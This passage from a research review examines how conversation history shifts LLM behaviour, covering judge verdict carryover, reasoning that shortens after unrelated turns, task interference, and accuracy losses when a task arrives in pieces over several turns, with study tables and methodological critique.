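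Earlier judgments seem to affect the models in two ways. Having judged other items makes them more lenient than they are in a fresh context. They are also about six points more likely to say "yes" after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one, a contrast effect like the one Gallup found with Gingrich and Dole. The five-point average understates the change because it combines scores that point in different directions. "Yes" answers rose by about nine points on average.

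The shift was larger when the model was unsure. d was −0.36 when its ten fresh-context answers were closely divided, compared with −0.15 when all ten agreed. People often most want a careful second opinion on such borderline items. Across all conditions, the majority verdict differed from the fresh-context majority 15.3% of the time, though chance would produce some of those flips on close calls.

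### What the length and position of the history show

The average score was about the same after 5 turns as after 50. A model that treated each verdict as further evidence should have kept shifting, so Temkit concludes that the effect saturates within five turns. The study has no data on shorter histories. But in a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 turns of mostly "no", and by 13 points with mostly "yes".

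Temkit also placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history that was otherwise balanced. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which Temkit takes as evidence that position doesn't matter. But balanced histories of the same length, tested on the same two models with the same code, had scored −0.30 and −0.45, an average of −0.375. The five mostly-"no" turns may have had no effect, in which case moving them couldn't show whether position matters.

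A better control replaced the earlier verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The score moved from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which is compatible with no effect, and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore depends on earlier judgments in the history, although some remained in Llama after the unrelated factual questions.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because 7.1% of the replies contained no clear yes or no. Many were hedged answers that began with something like "it depends". The value of d would be −0.03 if all of these replies had gone against the measured effect and −0.32 if all had gone with it. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide for an effect this small.

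### Fresh contexts and mixed orders

As a first remedy, Temkit recommends starting a fresh context for each item, at least when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences or the model is unsure. This costs more because the application has to resend the instructions with every item.

The second is to mix items that probably deserve a "yes" with ones that probably deserve a "no". Temkit tested this by having three models judge 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier verdicts kept in the conversation. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers climbed from 7% to 100%. When good and bad items alternated, the share didn't climb steadily, but the average score was −0.116, which Temkit describes as a remaining lean toward "no".

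This only weakly supports mixing. As Temkit acknowledges, answers to a list sorted from good to bad should move from "yes" to "no" even without carryover. The remaining lean has the same problem of direction as the main results. It is toward "yes" if Temkit scored it like the other balanced histories. The mixed order also moved the average further from the fresh-context baseline than the sorted order, whose score of −0.015 was compatible with zero. Mixing may prevent long one-sided runs, but it doesn't recover the verdicts a model would give in a fresh context.

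### Separating the verdicts from the cases

In Temkit's histories the verdicts were correct, so a run of "no" was also a run of bad code or unhealthy meals. The model could have been reacting to either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, varied the two separately. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy, a borderline request for a refund or similar benefit, and three past cases that closely resembled the request. In some versions the facts of the past cases justified approval, and in others they justified denial. The researchers then changed the recorded decisions or left them out. These are the shares of the 65 requests that the model approved, averaged over six tries:

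| Recorded decisions | Facts justify approval | Facts justify denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| All denied | 6% | 29% |

Without any past cases, the model approved 55% of the time. Recorded approvals raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points compared with recorded denials. Past cases whose facts deserved approval lowered it by 26 points compared with cases that deserved denial, probably because the new request looked weaker beside them. When the past verdicts are correct, these two effects oppose each other, so the net effect can be small or go either way. That could explain why Temkit found a modest contrast effect instead of simple repetition.

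These past cases came from a database lookup, not from the model's own turns. In a separate test with invented policies, Yao and colleagues put the recorded decisions in a user message, a model message or a lookup result. The decisions moved approval by 41 to 46 points in all three places, and labeling the text as the model's own made no detectable difference.

They also had the model itself decide three clear-cut cases before a borderline one. It approved the borderline case 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, with a 95% interval from 26.8 points less to 5.4 points more. The direction again suggests contrast, but the result is compatible with no effect.

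### Switching one word of the history

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, compared conversation histories that differed by a single token. The experiments used 22 open-weight models with half a billion to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and paired each subject's questions in both orders to make 3,600 pairs. The model read the first question, then a "Yes" or "No" that Armstrong had written as its answer, then the second question.

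The measure is a change in log-odds. If the model gives "Yes" a probability p and "No" the rest, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Armstrong defines the coupling of two questions as

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "Yes" to question 1 − log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "No" to question 1

One of the pairs is "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" As an invented example, suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering "Yes" to the hobby question after saying chess is a sport, and a 60% chance after saying it isn't. The log-odds are −0.85 and 0.41, so the coupling is −1.25. It is negative because a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely. A positive coupling would mean the two answers tend to match.

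A shift in log-odds can be measurable even when a model is almost certain of its answer, but it may then have little practical effect. Lowering the log-odds by 1.25 reduces a probability of 60% to 30%, but reduces 99.9% only to about 99.7%. In a fresh context, the instruction-tuned models, those trained further to follow instructions, were at least 99% certain of about two thirds of their second answers. Even so, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models. In the remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, it changed by 71 points, and the coupling was positive for every pair tested.

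That model was unusual, because in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models most couplings were negative, meaning that answering "Yes" to one question made a "Yes" to the next less likely. Some negative couplings make sense, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. In the three base models, which had no instruction tuning, most couplings were positive.

### A shared direction inside the model

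To find out how one word has this effect, Armstrong subtracted the model's hidden state after a first answer of "No" from its hidden state after "Yes". Armstrong calls the difference the question's commitment direction. The more closely two questions' commitment directions aligned, the higher their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. The relationship weakened but remained after Armstrong accounted for how similarly the questions were worded.

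The arrows also had a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them over many questions to get one shared direction for each model, then removed that direction while the model was running by replacing the part of the hidden state along it with a fixed average value at each step. This left no more than about 15% of the coupling in any of the 22 models. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

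This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the angles measured by Simhi and colleagues, because Armstrong changed the model's internal state and observed the effect on the answer. Part of the result is unsurprising, since the two conversations differ only in the word "Yes" or "No", and any procedure that erases that difference inside the model also erases the coupling. It is more surprising that one direction was enough for all four kinds of subject, including subjects Armstrong had not used to calculate it, because a model could have stored "chess is a sport" and "politicians are honest" in unrelated ways.

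However, the shared direction isn't specific to earlier answers and probably carries part of a general tendency to say yes or no. Removing it also changed how some models answered a single question with no history. Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of such questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% when Armstrong left the first token of the text untouched. Leaving that token untouched also kept the models' ability to predict ordinary text nearly intact. When it was included, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose fifteenfold.

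### Why the same signal can have opposite effects

Whether the stored signal made "Yes" more or less likely as the next answer depended mainly on how the model processed the signal when it reached the second question. Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared direction to the hidden state after a "No", which should make it more like the state after a "Yes". This raised the probability of "Yes" for some second questions and lowered it for others.

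Instruction tuning seems to affect this step. The added signal had the opposite effect for none of the questions in the base version of Mistral-7B, but for 49% in the instruction-tuned version. The share also rose with instruction tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, from 21% to 43%, and in Qwen3-4B, from 0% to 14%. It was 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B. Three pairs of models are too few to show which part of the training is responsible.

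The system prompt can also reverse the effect. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was prompted to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey, 12% of the couplings were positive, compared with 81% when it was prompted to be a helpful assistant. Kang audited the same model and also found that results changed sharply with the role in the prompt. For one survey pair from 1979, the difference between the two sides of the QQ equality went from about zero to −1, the lowest possible value.

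### When consistency makes sense

A coupling isn't necessarily a mistake, because Armstrong's main prompt asks for the answers of one random adult, and the first answer is evidence about who that adult is. Among the people Gallup asked about Clinton first, about 92% of those who called him honest also called Gore honest, compared with 38% of those who didn't. On Armstrong's scale, that is a coupling of about 3. It can arise because people hold different views, without the first answer changing anyone's mind. A model playing one of those people should link the two answers in a similar way.

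Probability theory offers a way to check for this kind of coherence. If a model has one consistent set of beliefs about two questions, then

P(B yes) = P(A yes) × P(B yes | A yes) + P(A no) × P(B yes | A no)

The left side is the answer to B in a fresh context, and the right side is the average answer to B after the model has answered A, weighted by how often it gives each answer to A. In the invented chess example, if the model calls chess a sport half the time, the right side is 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%. If the model also says "Yes" to the hobby question 45% of the time in a fresh context, the coupling is compatible with coherent beliefs. If it says "Yes" 70% of the time in a fresh context, both answers to the sport question lower that rate, so merely asking about sport has changed its judgment.

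Any gap between the two sides is an order effect of the kind Kang measured, so the model in that audit fails the test badly on most pairs. Armstrong's coupling can't show by itself whether a model's judgments are coherent, because it compares the two possible first answers without accounting for how often the model would give each one. The model would almost never give some of the answers Armstrong inserted. The reversal under a new system prompt is harder to reconcile with coherence, though, since whether a tomato is a fruit should affect the answer to whether it is a vegetable in much the same way for a survey respondent and an assistant.

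A model has less reason to be consistent when it judges separate items, since the quality of one programmer's code doesn't depend on the quality of another's. An earlier verdict can still be useful if it shows how strict the standard is, and Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy. In their own experiment, eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had an earlier score. That score carried no information, because the researchers had chosen it at random from the range below the pass mark of 4.

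The note lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points. In the one model where the researchers tried them, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect. The models had no information that the scores were random, so giving the scores some weight wasn't irrational, but it made the grades worse.

Yao and colleagues found that approvable past cases lowered the model's approval rate by 25 points on requests that human annotators would approve and by 23 points on requests they would deny. If the past cases had lowered the rate by revealing real weaknesses in the requests, it should have fallen mainly on those that people would deny. On the requests people would approve, the comparison with past cases moved the model away from the human answer.

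Removing the influence of earlier answers could make a model worse at tasks that require it to stay consistent from one turn to the next. Armstrong measured the side effects on general knowledge, text prediction and single answers, but not on these tasks.

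## Shorter reasoning and less checking after unrelated turns

Earlier verdicts can suggest how strict the next one should be, but a solved chemistry problem doesn't help with the geometry problem that follows. A model should therefore put as much work into the geometry problem as it would in a fresh context. Many models put in much less, and how much this matters depends on what they leave out.

### Reasoning tokens and self-checks

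A reasoning model is trained to write private reasoning, which is made up of reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. In the guide's example conversation, messages and answers carry over to the next turn but the reasoning does not. The model then reads a history in which a finished answer directly follows each question, however much reasoning the answer took.

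A model uses only part of its reasoning to find an answer. A model counting the divisors of 196 might factor it as 2² × 7², get 3 × 3 = 9 as its first candidate answer, and then list all the divisors as a self-check. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call everything a model writes after its first candidate answer "reflection".

### One problem in four settings

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings. The problem came alone, as the second question in a conversation that began with a different problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, or in one message with a second, independent problem. For the paired problems, the researchers averaged the accuracy and halved the token count. These are the accuracies and average reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice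 questions:

| | Alone | After another problem | After Shakespeare | Paired with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1%, 12,364 | 83.8%, 4,722 | 82.1%, 6,939 | 83.6%, 7,279 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1%, 3,638 | 78.5%, 1,353 | 82.6%, 2,047 | 79.8%, 2,219 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3%, 10,762 | 72.5%, 4,476 | 57.6%, 3,711 | 64.0%, 7,466 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6%, 12,927 | 88.7%, 3,334 | 89.6%, 10,922 | 89.4%, 7,918 |
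| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6%, 11,121 | 73.2%, 4,669 | 78.0%, 7,619 | 70.7%, 7,635 |

A single earlier problem shortened the models' reasoning by 58% to 74%. Accuracy losses varied much more. Qwen lost 1.3 points, which is two or three questions out of 198 and could easily be chance, while gpt-oss lost 5.8 points and Kimi lost 8.4.

The second benchmark, IMOAnswerBench, has 400 olympiad-level math problems:

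| | Alone | After another problem | After Shakespeare | Paired with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 | 67.0%, 17,404 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 62.4%, 20,165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 | 71.0%, 7,530 | 67.0%, 6,252 | 52.8%, 5,635 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 | 69.3%, 19,831 | 64.0%, 11,876 | 64.0%, 17,408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8%, 23,090 | 82.5%, 21,693 | 80.3%, 19,879 | 67.0%, 13,653 |
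| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 | 72.8%, 30,421 | 70.8%, 23,380 | 65.0%, 19,630 |

An earlier problem had a weaker effect here. Gemini's reasoning shrank by only 6%, and Kimi's grew by 3%, although the paper's text describes the shortening as common to all the models. Kimi's reasoning did shrink in other cases, by 21% after Shakespeare and by more than half in the GPQA-Diamond conversations.

Accuracy fell most clearly after an earlier problem in a third test, which used 1,055 programming tasks. Qwen's reasoning shrank from 22,837 tokens to 6,222, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. Reasoning by gpt-oss shrank from 10,666 tokens to 6,156, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 83%. With that many tasks, a six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

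### Length, content and training

The length of the added text clearly matters. On MATH-500, an easier set of math problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half. The subject of the text seems to matter little. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with proofs of olympiad lemmas, Qwen used 15,465 tokens instead of 16,415, with almost the same accuracy.

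But length can't be the whole explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, one earlier problem shortened the reasoning of four of the five models more than the Shakespeare text did, though the problem was far shorter. One possible reason is in-context learning, where the model sees a hard question followed directly by a brief answer and continues in the same style. That would also fit the weaker effect on olympiad problems, if their written answers are longer. The researchers did not test this, which would require comparing histories of equal length, some with brief answers and some with long ones.

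The effect is stronger when a model reasons before answering. On MATH-500, a long irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output by 53% with reasoning switched on and by 19% with it off. The researchers also tested several versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training. All three reasoning versions, including the one from the earliest stage of reasoning training, wrote less after unrelated turns, while the version without reasoning wrote slightly more.

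### Most of the cut comes after the first answer

A model could save tokens by finding the answer faster or by stopping sooner once it has one. To tell these apart, the researchers located the first candidate answer in each piece of reasoning on MATH-500. The table gives the average number of tokens on either side of it:

| | Before it, alone | Before it, after another problem | After it, alone | After it, after another problem |
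|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 753 | 2,624 | 2,072 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 533 | 4,115 | 2,484 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 649 | 1,273 | 742 |

After unrelated turns, the models did nearly as much reasoning to reach a first answer as they did without them, and 93% to 99% of the reduction in tokens came from the reasoning after that answer. This later reasoning normally made up 66% to 88% of the total, so it would have accounted for only that share of the reduction if all the reasoning had shrunk evenly.

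Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated text in front of a problem made Qwen3-32B check its work less, even when its reasoning up to that point was the same. They took reasoning that the model had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had it write 64 new ones with different amounts of text in front of the problem. With the problem alone, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. This rose to 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare in front and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The word "wait", which often introduces a self-check, appeared in 11% of the continuations with the problem alone and in 5% with the longest text. "Alternatively" fell from 17% to 5%. Because the working before the cut was identical in each comparison, these differences can't be explained by the model having taken a different route that needed less checking.

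Earlier turns had the same effect in two other models. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B had written after another problem and varied the conversation before it. The reasoning ended within 64 tokens 5% of the time with no history, 11% with one earlier exchange and 20% with four. For Gemma, the figures were 17%, 34% and 39%. A block of Shakespeare barely changed Gemma's stopping rate, so irrelevant text alone doesn't explain the increase in that model.

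### Higher confidence in the same working

A model might stop checking because it is more confident in its answer. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B shortly before the end of its reasoning and had it rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so the researchers compared how often it chose the highest. For reasoning that it had written in a fresh context, it did so 62% of the time when shown the problem alone, 78% when an earlier exchange came before the problem and 90% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare did.

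The pattern had already appeared halfway through the reasoning, with shares of 38%, 49% and 58%. It was much weaker when the model gave a number from 0 to 99, with the share of top scores rising only from 86% to 89% after an earlier exchange and to 90% with Shakespeare. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on how one asks.

The added text contained no evidence about the solution, so the extra confidence had no basis. That confidence may explain why the model stops earlier, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the context could raise the stated confidence and shorten the checking separately. The study did not look for a mechanism inside the model.

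### Attempts to restore the missing work

If less checking causes the errors, then more checking should remove them. Rodionov and colleagues took olympiad solutions that two models had written after Shakespeare and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." The models continued either with the plays still in the context or with the plays removed:

| | Original answer after Shakespeare | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | Problem alone from the start |
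|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

For Gemma, a check in a clean context recovered most of the loss, but the same check with the plays present recovered little. Irrelevant text therefore seems to make Gemma's checks less effective as well as less frequent. For Qwen, even a check without the plays recovered less than a quarter of the loss, so some of its errors must have a cause that rechecking the finished solution once doesn't fix.

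Instructions to work harder had a limited effect. The researchers tried several and reported the best, an instruction to use "absolute maximum" effort and take no shortcuts. It lengthened gpt-oss's reasoning by about 14% both with and without Shakespeare, so the plays still shortened the reasoning by 51%. With the instruction, accuracy after Shakespeare rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma but fell by 2.2 for gpt-oss. Qwen improved while using slightly fewer reasoning tokens, another sign that token count is an imperfect measure of how well a model is working.

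Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) restored the reasoning length almost completely. The researchers trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on a tenth of its original examples, most of them now preceded by irrelevant text or unrelated exchanges. On MATH-500, with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the context, the original model wrote 1,611 reasoning tokens and the retrained one wrote 2,606, close to the 2,869 it wrote for a problem alone. The conversation still lowered the retrained model's accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%, a drop of 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the original model. With 16,000 tokens of conversation, retraining reduced the drop slightly, from 2.3 points to 1.6.

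Training can make a model write as much as it would in a fresh context without the extra writing improving its answers. Shorter reasoning is therefore a useful warning that the context has changed how the model works, but it probably accounts for only part of the lost accuracy.

### A fault or a saving

Much of the checking that models do in a fresh context achieves little. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of math problems. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. When the researchers cut reflection short automatically, the models used 24.5% fewer reasoning tokens and accuracy fell by at most 2.9%.

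By that standard, Gemini's result on GPQA-Diamond after an earlier problem looks good, since it used 74% fewer tokens and scored only 0.9 points lower. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, recommend deliberately shortening reasoning like this. They put up to 15 questions from the same dataset into one prompt for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. The average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Part of the gain came from questions that, when asked one at a time, had led a model to second-guess itself until it ran out of tokens, which counted as a wrong answer. The average improvement may not be typical, because over a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from one dataset, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose from 70% to 71%.

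Harder problems give a different result. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) also gave models several questions at once. DeepSeek-R1 kept its 96% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but fell from 82% to 52% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Pan and colleagues attribute part of such losses to too much reasoning, since models trained to be concise kept more of their accuracy. A model given several hard problems in one message has to divide its effort among them and can use too much on the first, but this would not explain a loss of accuracy when the model has already finished the earlier problem.

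To test the role of difficulty, Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma and gpt-oss attempt 30 olympiad problems, one at a time and 50 times each, both alone and after text from Shakespeare. They sorted the problems by how often the models solved them alone. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. On easy problems, most checks only confirm an answer that is already right, so losing them does little harm to accuracy.

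Shorter reasoning can be efficient on easy problems and a fault on hard ones, but the model isn't adjusting to difficulty here, because an unrelated conversation has no bearing on how hard the next problem is. If 4,722 tokens are enough for a science question, Qwen wastes more than 7,000 when it gets the question alone. If they aren't enough, it reasons too little when the question comes second. Either way, it counts as shortcut answering, and a test that scores only final answers may miss it, as with Luchins's water jars.

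### Earlier work on switching tasks

Researchers had noticed that unrelated turns affect accuracy before they measured reasoning length. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, defined a task-switch as a conversation that moves from one distinct task to another. They gave four models of that period six exchanges of one task, with correct answers written in, and then a question from a different task. The table shows the change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, as a percentage of the fresh-context accuracy. The last column has no switch:

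| | After news summaries | After film-review ratings | After more algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −10% | +2% | +16% |
| GPT-4 | −8% | −9% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | −19% | −13% | −1% |
| Mistral-7B | −23% | +12% | +33% |

The results are mixed, and some are very uncertain (GPT-3.5's 10% drop has a margin of error of ±11). When the final task was to rate a film review, most changes were under 3%. Gupta and colleagues found that the length of the answers to the first task did not explain the pattern, and that a measure of how different the two tasks were explained it only slightly.

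They also proposed a measure that works without knowing the right answer. If r* is the model's most probable reply to a question u in a fresh context, and h is the history, the sensitivity is the average over many questions of

log [ P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h) ]

A positive value means that the history makes the fresh-context reply less likely. Mistral's value after film reviews was 0.83, so the probability of that reply typically fell by a factor of about 2.3. Its accuracy still rose, so a positive value can reflect a change for the better.

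*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) extended the idea to models that also read images. After three text-only exchanges, GPT-4.1-mini scored 30% lower on questions about images than after three exchanges of the same image task. In the other direction, from images to text, the drop was 3%. Switching between tasks that need reasoning and tasks that don't caused no measurable further drop. But the comparison history consisted of worked examples of the task being tested, so some of the drop may come from not having those examples.

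### Tests for fixation

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps using an old method, which neither task-switch study did. They used an experiment designed for students. A problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? takes several steps. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so adding 5 and 9 is enough. Students who begin with the longer kind use the shortcut less often when it becomes available.

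Haq and colleagues gave six long problems and six shortcut problems to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Seeing the long problems first mostly helped with the shortcut problems. With step-by-step reasoning, both Llama models went from three correct answers to four, and GPT-4o stayed at four. The number of steps didn't change, so there was no clear sign of human-like fixation. When the researchers say their results reflect mental sets, they are referring to the extra steps the models took when told to reason step by step, not to any effect of the earlier problems.

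This is weak evidence that models are free of fixation, partly because a single problem changes a score by 17 points. The models also took three steps on every kind of problem when they reasoned and one step when they didn't, regardless of what came first. If a model never uses the shortcut in a fresh context, the test can't detect whether practice makes it overlook one.

A newer test gives the habit a visible cost. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave AI agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, of which only one group worked at any time. Partway through a session, the working group changed without notice, and the agents could discover this only from failed calls. Ye ran copies of the same session with and without the change. These are the shares of turns on which the agents completed the task:

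| | No change | Switch to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |

The first three models called the same set of tool groups on every turn in 50% to 66% of the stretches that followed a change. GPT-5.5 did so in 9% and usually kept calling several groups, which took extra calls but kept the working one in use. Some of the avoidance of the new group was reasonable, because any earlier call to it had failed. However, an agent that keeps using tools after they stop working is ignoring newer evidence. When Ye added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek moved most of their calls to the working group, while MiMo and Gemini hardly changed.

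## Early guesses and errors that later answers reuse

Some agents in Ye's test kept calling a tool that had worked earlier but had since broken. A chat model can also keep relying on an answer that was wrong from the start, or that it gave before the user had finished describing the task.

### One task told in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving a model a whole task at once with giving it the same task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces with one detail each. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, table captions or document summaries, or to solve school math problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

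In one of the math problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting.

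Suppose the model answers "three hours" after the fourth message, which fits everything the user has said so far (60/20 = 3). When the user then mentions the melting, a model that starts over will get five hours. A model that builds on its earlier answer may work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 24/20 = 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2. That is too short, because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours, leaving Jay with only about 50.

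The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored 95% as high as they did on the original wording. When the pieces arrived over a conversation, they scored only 61% as high on average. Rewording the instructions as pieces therefore explains little of the loss. The models also had an advantage in the split conversations, because they could answer several times and the conversation ended at the first right answer.

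GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries. o3 lost 36% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%, even though both reason before answering. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a task into just two pieces lowered scores. Translation scores hardly fell, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the ones before it.

### Aptitude and unreliability

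Laban and Hayashi used the ten runs to separate two kinds of decline. For each instruction, with scores from 0 to 100,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

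The paper includes an invented example with ten instructions. When each instruction is given in a single message, the model solves nine of them in every run and the tenth in none, so its average is 90. In conversation, its average could fall to 60 in two ways. It could fail three more instructions in every run, which would lower its aptitude to 60 and leave its unreliability at zero. Or it could solve each of the nine instructions in only six or seven runs out of ten, which would leave its aptitude at 90 and raise its unreliability from zero to 90.

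The results are closer to the case where the model can still solve most tasks but no longer does so every time. However, the aptitude and unreliability measures are coarse when each run either passes or fails. A task that a model solves anywhere from two to eight times in ten gets the best possible aptitude score and the worst possible unreliability score. Almost any moderate fall in the chance of success therefore looks like unreliability, whatever its cause.

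Making the model's choice of words less random helped little when a task was split across several messages. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 41.0 to 31.8 points for split tasks, compared with a fall from 17.8 to 2.8 for tasks given in one message. In a split task, a small difference in an early reply can lead to a different guess, and the rest of the conversation then builds on that guess.

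### Signs that the early answer does the damage

Laban and Hayashi suspect that models guess too soon and then rely on the guess. On the code and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't establish that early guesses lower scores, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on problems they would have misjudged anyway. A correct first answer also ended the conversation, so it could be counted as late even if it came after only a few turns.

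The answers appeared to retain material from earlier attempts. Entirely correct programs averaged 850 characters when they came from split conversations and 668 when they came from single messages.

Firmer evidence comes from an attempt to fix the problem. After a split conversation, the simulated user restated every piece in one last message, and the model answered again. In another version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

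| | List of pieces in a fresh context | In pieces | In pieces, restated at the end | In pieces, restated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Restating the task at the end gave the model the same information as the list did, but the scores were still 14 to 18 points lower. Missing information can't explain that gap, so the earlier turns must have caused it, through their content or their length.

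In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied wrong final answers to problems that the model could usually solve when given in a single message. They had GPT-4o read the conversations, and it attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. A model's reading of a transcript is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the earlier reply. But the researchers also found that final answers resembled the previous reply about as closely when the conversation ended well as when it ended badly, so the models seem to reuse their last answer regardless of its quality.

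### A misunderstanding between user and model

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the loss differently. They regard a provisional answer as a sensible response to an incomplete request, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies. The trouble starts when the user gives the next detail without objecting, because the model takes this as approval of its answer even though the user may be dissatisfied. The simulated users in the split tasks never correct a wrong assumption, so the misunderstanding can grow.

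Liu and colleagues express the idea as a sum over everything the user might intend:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

A model's reply depends on its guess at what the user wants, P(intent | conversation), and on its skill at a task it has understood, P(reply | intent). Some researchers argue that only the guess gets worse in a conversation, and that larger models will not fix this because the user has left out information that no model could recover.

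Their remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model then receives only that request. The mediator follows a short set of rules, which another model worked out from a few failed conversations and the successful single-message versions of the same tasks. These are the average scores on four pass/fail tasks:

| | One message | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
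|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

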